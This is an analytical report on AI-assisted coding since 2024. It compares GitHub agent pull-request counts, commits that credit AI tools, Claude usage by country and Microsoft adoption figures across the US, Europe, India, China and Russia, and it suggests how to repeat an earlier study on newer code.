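Complaints fell, possibly because agents became cheaper and more accurate, more employers started paying for them, or people got used to them and worried less. A company could test whether cost limits use by paying for subscriptions in some randomly chosen Indian offices and not in others, then comparing how much AI-written code each group produces. A similar experiment in Germany could test whether employer permission limits use by giving some randomly chosen offices clear approval to use AI.

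## Usage records since 2024, and whether the gaps have lasted

Companies that run AI services and code platforms can count how much people use AI instead of asking them. Their records continue past the end of 2024, where the *Science* data stop, and show a huge rise in the use of AI for coding worldwide. The records are less useful for judging whether the gaps between countries have lasted, because most count people, conversations or commits instead of AI-written code, and those from American AI companies leave out China and Russia.

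### How far the worldwide level has moved

Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, about six times as many as in March, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). Their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to more than 40% in those six months. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, and Constantin (2026), in *GitHub Universe*, give the same share. All three articles rely on GitHub's count, so they don't confirm it independently.

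Judging by the same figures, people didn't start fewer pull requests. In March, agents started about 18 million, or 17% of roughly 108 million, which leaves 90 million others. In September, agents started 110 million, or just over 40% of at most 275 million, which leaves up to 165 million others. Even if the agents' share in September had been 50%, the other 110 million would have exceeded March's 90 million. Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* reports that commits also grew, reaching 7.4 billion a month, six times the level of a year earlier.

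Microsoft owns GitHub but has published much smaller numbers. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports 2.3 million pull requests associated with AI agents in March 2026, while GitHub's figures imply 18 million. Part of the gap may arise because Microsoft counted only pull requests that a project accepted. But its count of pushes (uploads of new commits) is also far lower, at 380 million for the first quarter of 2026, compared with GitHub's 17.9 billion in the year to September. Microsoft's data may therefore cover only part of GitHub, such as public projects. Even by Microsoft's count, agent pull requests rose 28-fold in ten months.

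### Why 40% is not an update of 29%

The AI shares of 29% and 40% are not comparable, so they are not evidence of a rise. The 29% covers Python functions by developers in the United States, while the 40% covers pull requests from everywhere, in any language. The two figures also differ in what counts as AI. The 40% excludes pull requests started by a person, even those full of code from autocomplete or a chatbot.

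Suppose a project receives ten pull requests. Agents draft four of them, with one function each, and people start the other six, with five functions each, for a total of 34 functions. If the people write all their functions by hand, AI's share of the functions is 4 out of 34, or 12%. If AI writes half of the people's functions, its share is 19 out of 34, or 56%. Agents draft 40% of the pull requests in both cases.

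A reviewer may also rewrite or reject an agent's draft, and developers who work alone often commit code directly without opening a pull request. The AI share in the United States has almost certainly risen since 2024, because developers now use agents in addition to autocomplete and chat, but GitHub's 40% figure can't be used to measure the increase.

### Commits that name an AI tool

Some commits carry an explicit sign of AI, such as a line that lists a coding tool as co-author. The software engineer Andrew Nesbitt searched for these signs in 5,682 GitHub projects behind the packages that other software depends on most. The share of commits with such a sign rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять раз* (Antipov, 2026).

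These are minimum figures, because the method can't detect AI use that nobody disclosed. They also depend on which projects are included. The research firm RedMonk found signs of AI in under 1% of commits in 15 infrastructure projects. Nesbitt looked for the same two types of sign and found them in 0.54% of commits in those 15 projects, but in 3.57% in his larger collection. Within the larger collection, ten projects supplied 41% of all the marked commits, and most active projects had none.

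The count has no breakdown by country, and a breakdown could easily mislead. Whether a commit carries a mark depends on the tool and its settings as well as on how much code the AI wrote. Claude Code accounted for 57% of the tools named, and Anthropic doesn't offer it in China or Russia. If programmers there use domestic tools that leave no mark, those countries would appear to use little AI even if it wrote much of their code.

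### Claude use per head

Anthropic publishes figures by country in its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. For each edition up to March 2026, it sampled about a million conversations from one week on Claude.ai, its chat service, and had Claude sort them by type of task. It located users by IP address.

The index adjusts for population:

**usage index = country's share of Claude.ai use / country's share of working-age population**

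A score of 1 means that a country's share of Claude use equals its share of the working-age population. The United States accounted for 21.6% of use in August 2025 and about 6% of the working-age population in the comparison, so its score was 3.62.

The table shows these scores alongside the AI shares from the *Science* study and Microsoft's estimates of how many people use generative AI for any purpose. India's figure in the last column is for late 2025 and comes from *India ranks 64th globally in AI adoption* (2026), a news article on an earlier edition of Microsoft's report.

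| Country | AI share, end of 2024 (%) | Claude usage index, August 2025 | People aged 15–64 using generative AI, early 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 29 | 3.62 | 31.3 |
| Germany | 23–24 | 1.84 | 31.1 |
| France | 23–24 | 1.94 | 47.8 |
| India | 20 | 0.27 | 15.7 |
| Russia | 15 | not offered | no figure |
| China | 12 | not offered | no figure |

The Claude scores rank the four open-access countries in the same order as the AI shares, but the differences are far larger. The American score is almost twice the French and German scores and 13 times India's. The differences are larger mostly because the scores measure use per head of population. A programmer in Bangalore may use Claude as much as one in Seattle, but India has hundreds of millions of working-age people who don't work at a computer.

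The share of use that goes to coding allows a fairer comparison. In August 2025, coding made up over half of Claude.ai use in India, compared with about a third worldwide. The best guide for the United States is Anthropic's *How Australia Uses Claude* (2026), which reports that in February 2026 the coding share in rich English-speaking countries was about nine percentage points below the global figure. That suggests coding made up roughly a quarter of American use.

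With those proportions, American coding conversations would be about 5.6% of all Claude.ai use (26% of 21.6%), and Indian ones at least 3.6% (half of 7.2%). The American total would then be about 1.5 times the Indian one. The gap per developer would be even smaller, since the United States also had more developers on GitHub, according to the 2025 Octoverse ranking that It's FOSS reproduces. The estimate is rough and covers only one product, but it is close to the ratio of 1.5 between the two countries' AI shares in 2024, and far below 13.

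The scores don't cover China and Russia, but conversations from users there may be counted under other countries. Someone in Shanghai who reaches Claude through a VPN has an IP address in another country, such as Singapore or the United States, and Anthropic would count the conversation there. OpenAI's records of ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, have a similar limitation.

### Whether India has kept catching up

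India had the strongest claim to be catching up in 2024, but on Claude's usage index it was no closer to the United States in February 2026 than it had been in August 2025. Its index was 0.27 in August. By November its share of all use had fallen to 5.8%, according to Anthropic's brief on India, which gives an index of about 0.22. *Claude AI Usage by Country* (Rozumny, 2026) lists the same score for India and 3.69 for the United States. By February India was back up to 0.28, according to Business Today's *India ranks low on Claude usage, but leads in coding* (2026), while the American score had passed 4.

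The coding estimate moves in the same direction. Software tasks made up 45.2% of Indian use in November, still the highest share of any country, but given India's smaller total, they came to 2.6% of all Claude.ai use. American coding use would then have been a little over twice as large, up from one and a half times in August. But single weeks are weak evidence of a trend. France's score rose from 1.94 to 2.66 in the same three months, and the August score may have been too low because August is the main French holiday month.

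Other countries behind the leaders didn't gain much either. In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026) found no sign that countries with low use were catching up, or that those with high use were pulling away, between August and November. Anthropic (2026) reported in March that use had become slightly more concentrated by February, with the top 20 countries' share of population-adjusted use up from 45% to 48%.

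AI-written code may have kept spreading in India even though the country's score fell. Programmers have been moving their work from the chat service to Claude Code, which the country scores don't cover. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in traffic through Anthropic's API, much of which comes from Claude Code. If Indian programmers switched early, their move would lower India's score.

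The newest edition is harder to compare with earlier ones because Anthropic (2026) switched in June to sampling conversations continuously, and the edition's main text gives no per-head figures by country. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia then led the world with more than six times the use expected for its population, up from 4.1 times in February. Some of that increase could be due to the new sampling.

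There is better evidence on how Indians use Claude than on whether they are catching up in AI-written code. On Anthropic's five-point scale for how much users leave to the AI, India scored 3.60 in November, compared with 3.38 worldwide. People who hand over whole tasks should get more AI-written functions per conversation than people who ask for an explanation and type the code themselves. But Indians tend to ask for websites and mobile apps, whose code is often in languages other than Python, so a repeat of the *Science* study could miss much of India's progress if it again covered only Python.

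Claude use also follows income closely. Countries with 1% higher GDP per working-age person have about 0.7% more Claude use per head, so a country ten times as rich would have about five times the use. India's use is about what its income predicts. This is consistent with subscriptions being too expensive for many Indian developers, but richer countries also tend to have better internet connections and more office jobs. Because the gap shrinks so much when only coding is counted, the number of people in computer work probably matters more than the price.

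India's developer population has kept growing. GitHub counted 21.9 million developers there in its 2025 Octoverse report, according to SMEStreet's *India Becomes Second Largest Developer Community on GitHub*, and 27 million by April 2026, according to IANS's *India’s developer community surges to 27 million on GitHub* (2026). About a fifth of the 27 million had therefore joined since the earlier count. If newcomers in India use AI ten percentage points more than veterans, as in the American data, they could raise the national share by at most about two points. The real effect would probably be smaller, since India already had many newcomers and new accounts tend to be less active.

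Developers in India made close to 446 million commits in 2025, compared with more than 1.06 billion in the United States, according to *Software Collaboration Hits 5 Billion GitHub Commits* by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property. These totals include commits made with and without AI, so they don't measure AI use.

### General AI use in France, Germany and the United States

Microsoft measures the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the period, whether for coding or anything else. It starts from anonymized data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices, operating systems and internet access. The accuracy of the result depends on Microsoft's assumptions about people who use other companies' devices.

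In early 2026, 47.8% of people in France used AI, the fifth-highest share in the world, compared with about 31% in both the United States and Germany. But in the *Science* study, AI wrote a larger share of code in the United States than in France or Germany, which were level. General AI use therefore does not explain the differences in AI-written code among these three countries.

Widespread casual use of chatbots in a country probably doesn't imply that its programmers rely on AI. France was already well ahead of Germany in general use in the second half of 2025, at 44.0% against 28.6%, and if general use and coding use went together, I would expect some trace of so large a difference in the code. However, the comparison spans more than a year, so France could have pulled ahead in coding since 2024.

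The American lead over France and Germany may therefore have survived, shrunk or disappeared since 2024, and Microsoft's data aren't enough to determine which. Claude usage suggests that the lead has survived or shrunk, because the American score was still about 40% higher than France's in November 2025. But Claude is an American product that arrived late in Europe, and French programmers may prefer Mistral, so Claude usage may overstate the American lead.

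### Whether Chinese models have closed China's gap

In the Complexity Science Hub's press release, Wachs says that domestic breakthroughs like DeepSeek suggest China's gap "may close quickly". His reasoning is sound as far as access goes, because a programmer in China can use DeepSeek without a VPN or a foreign phone number. In July 2025, Alibaba released Qwen3-Coder and the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, two strong coding models that anyone can download and run on their own servers, where no provider can block them.

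Microsoft's report on the second half of 2025 lists DeepSeek's strongest adoption in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and Belarus (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in any of these countries. This is good evidence that blocks on access had left a demand for AI that American companies weren't meeting. However, the evidence concerns AI use in general, and many of these people presumably use DeepSeek only for things other than coding.

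General use in China doesn't seem to have grown sharply after that. In the second half of 2025, China ranked above India, at 15.7%, but outside Microsoft's top 25, which ended at 27.8%, so its level was between those two figures and below the American 28.3%. China is also absent from Microsoft's list of the 15 fastest-growing economies between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, so its number of users per head grew by less than 25%. The list starts too late to capture the first rush to DeepSeek in January 2025, and Microsoft may have little data on what people do on Chinese phones.

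The strongest evidence for Wachs's expectation is JetBrains' 2026 survey, in which agents wrote at least 26% of the average Chinese respondent's code. If the American AI share grew steadily between the study's figures for 2022 and 2024, it passed 26% in about August 2024. The Chinese minimum is therefore compatible with China having caught up completely or still being almost two years behind. The true Chinese figure is probably well above the minimum, but there is no American figure to compare it with.

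Wachs could also be right that access has improved but wrong that the gap has narrowed. Better domestic models remove a disadvantage for programmers in China, but the earlier comparison with India and Europe suggests that this disadvantage accounted for at most eight to 12 points of the 17-point gap. American programmers also got better tools in 2025 and 2026, so China's share could have grown faster in relative terms while falling further behind in percentage points, as it did before 2025.

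### Russia's faster growth

Russia ranked fifteenth on Microsoft's list of fast-growing economies. The share of Russians who use AI rose by 24.6% between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with about 18% worldwide. This growth and DeepSeek's popularity in Russia suggest that the barriers of 2024 matter less than they did. DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so its users avoid the problem of paying a foreign company with a Russian bank card.

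None of this measures code. Russia has plenty of programmers to study, ranking ninth on GitHub's 2025 list of countries by number of developers, but the list doesn't cover their AI use. The Microsoft figures make it more likely that Russia's AI share has risen faster than it did before 2025. It is unclear whether it has risen faster than the American share.

### Repeating the study on newer code

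Repeating the *Science* study on commits from 2025 and 2026 would directly test whether the gaps have lasted. The study would need some changes, because agents have changed the kind of code being committed as well as the amount.

The classifier would need examples of code from agents, which could come from commits that name an AI tool. These commits come from real projects, unlike the original training examples, and many have an author whose profile gives a country. Researchers could run the classifier on such commits from each of the six countries and see how much AI-written code it misses in each. Commits that name Chinese tools would be especially valuable, if enough programmers leave the names in.

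Agents also make code harder to assign to a country, because an agent that commits under its own account has no location. The study's method would drop this code and so underestimate AI use most where people delegate most. For now the loss may be small, because Nesbitt found that commits with an agent as the author had barely increased. Most of the growth came from commits that list a person as the author and credit the AI for helping.

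A sample of 2,000 developers per country might no longer be large enough either. Suppose most developers write 25 functions a year, but one in a hundred runs agents that produce 5,000 (these numbers are invented). A typical sample would contain 20 of these heavy users, who would account for about two-thirds of all functions. By chance, another sample might contain only 11 or as many as 29, and their share would then range from about 53% to 75%. Two countries with identical habits could therefore appear 15 points apart. Averaging over developers as well as over functions would show whether a gap between countries comes from programmers in general or from a few heavy users of agents.
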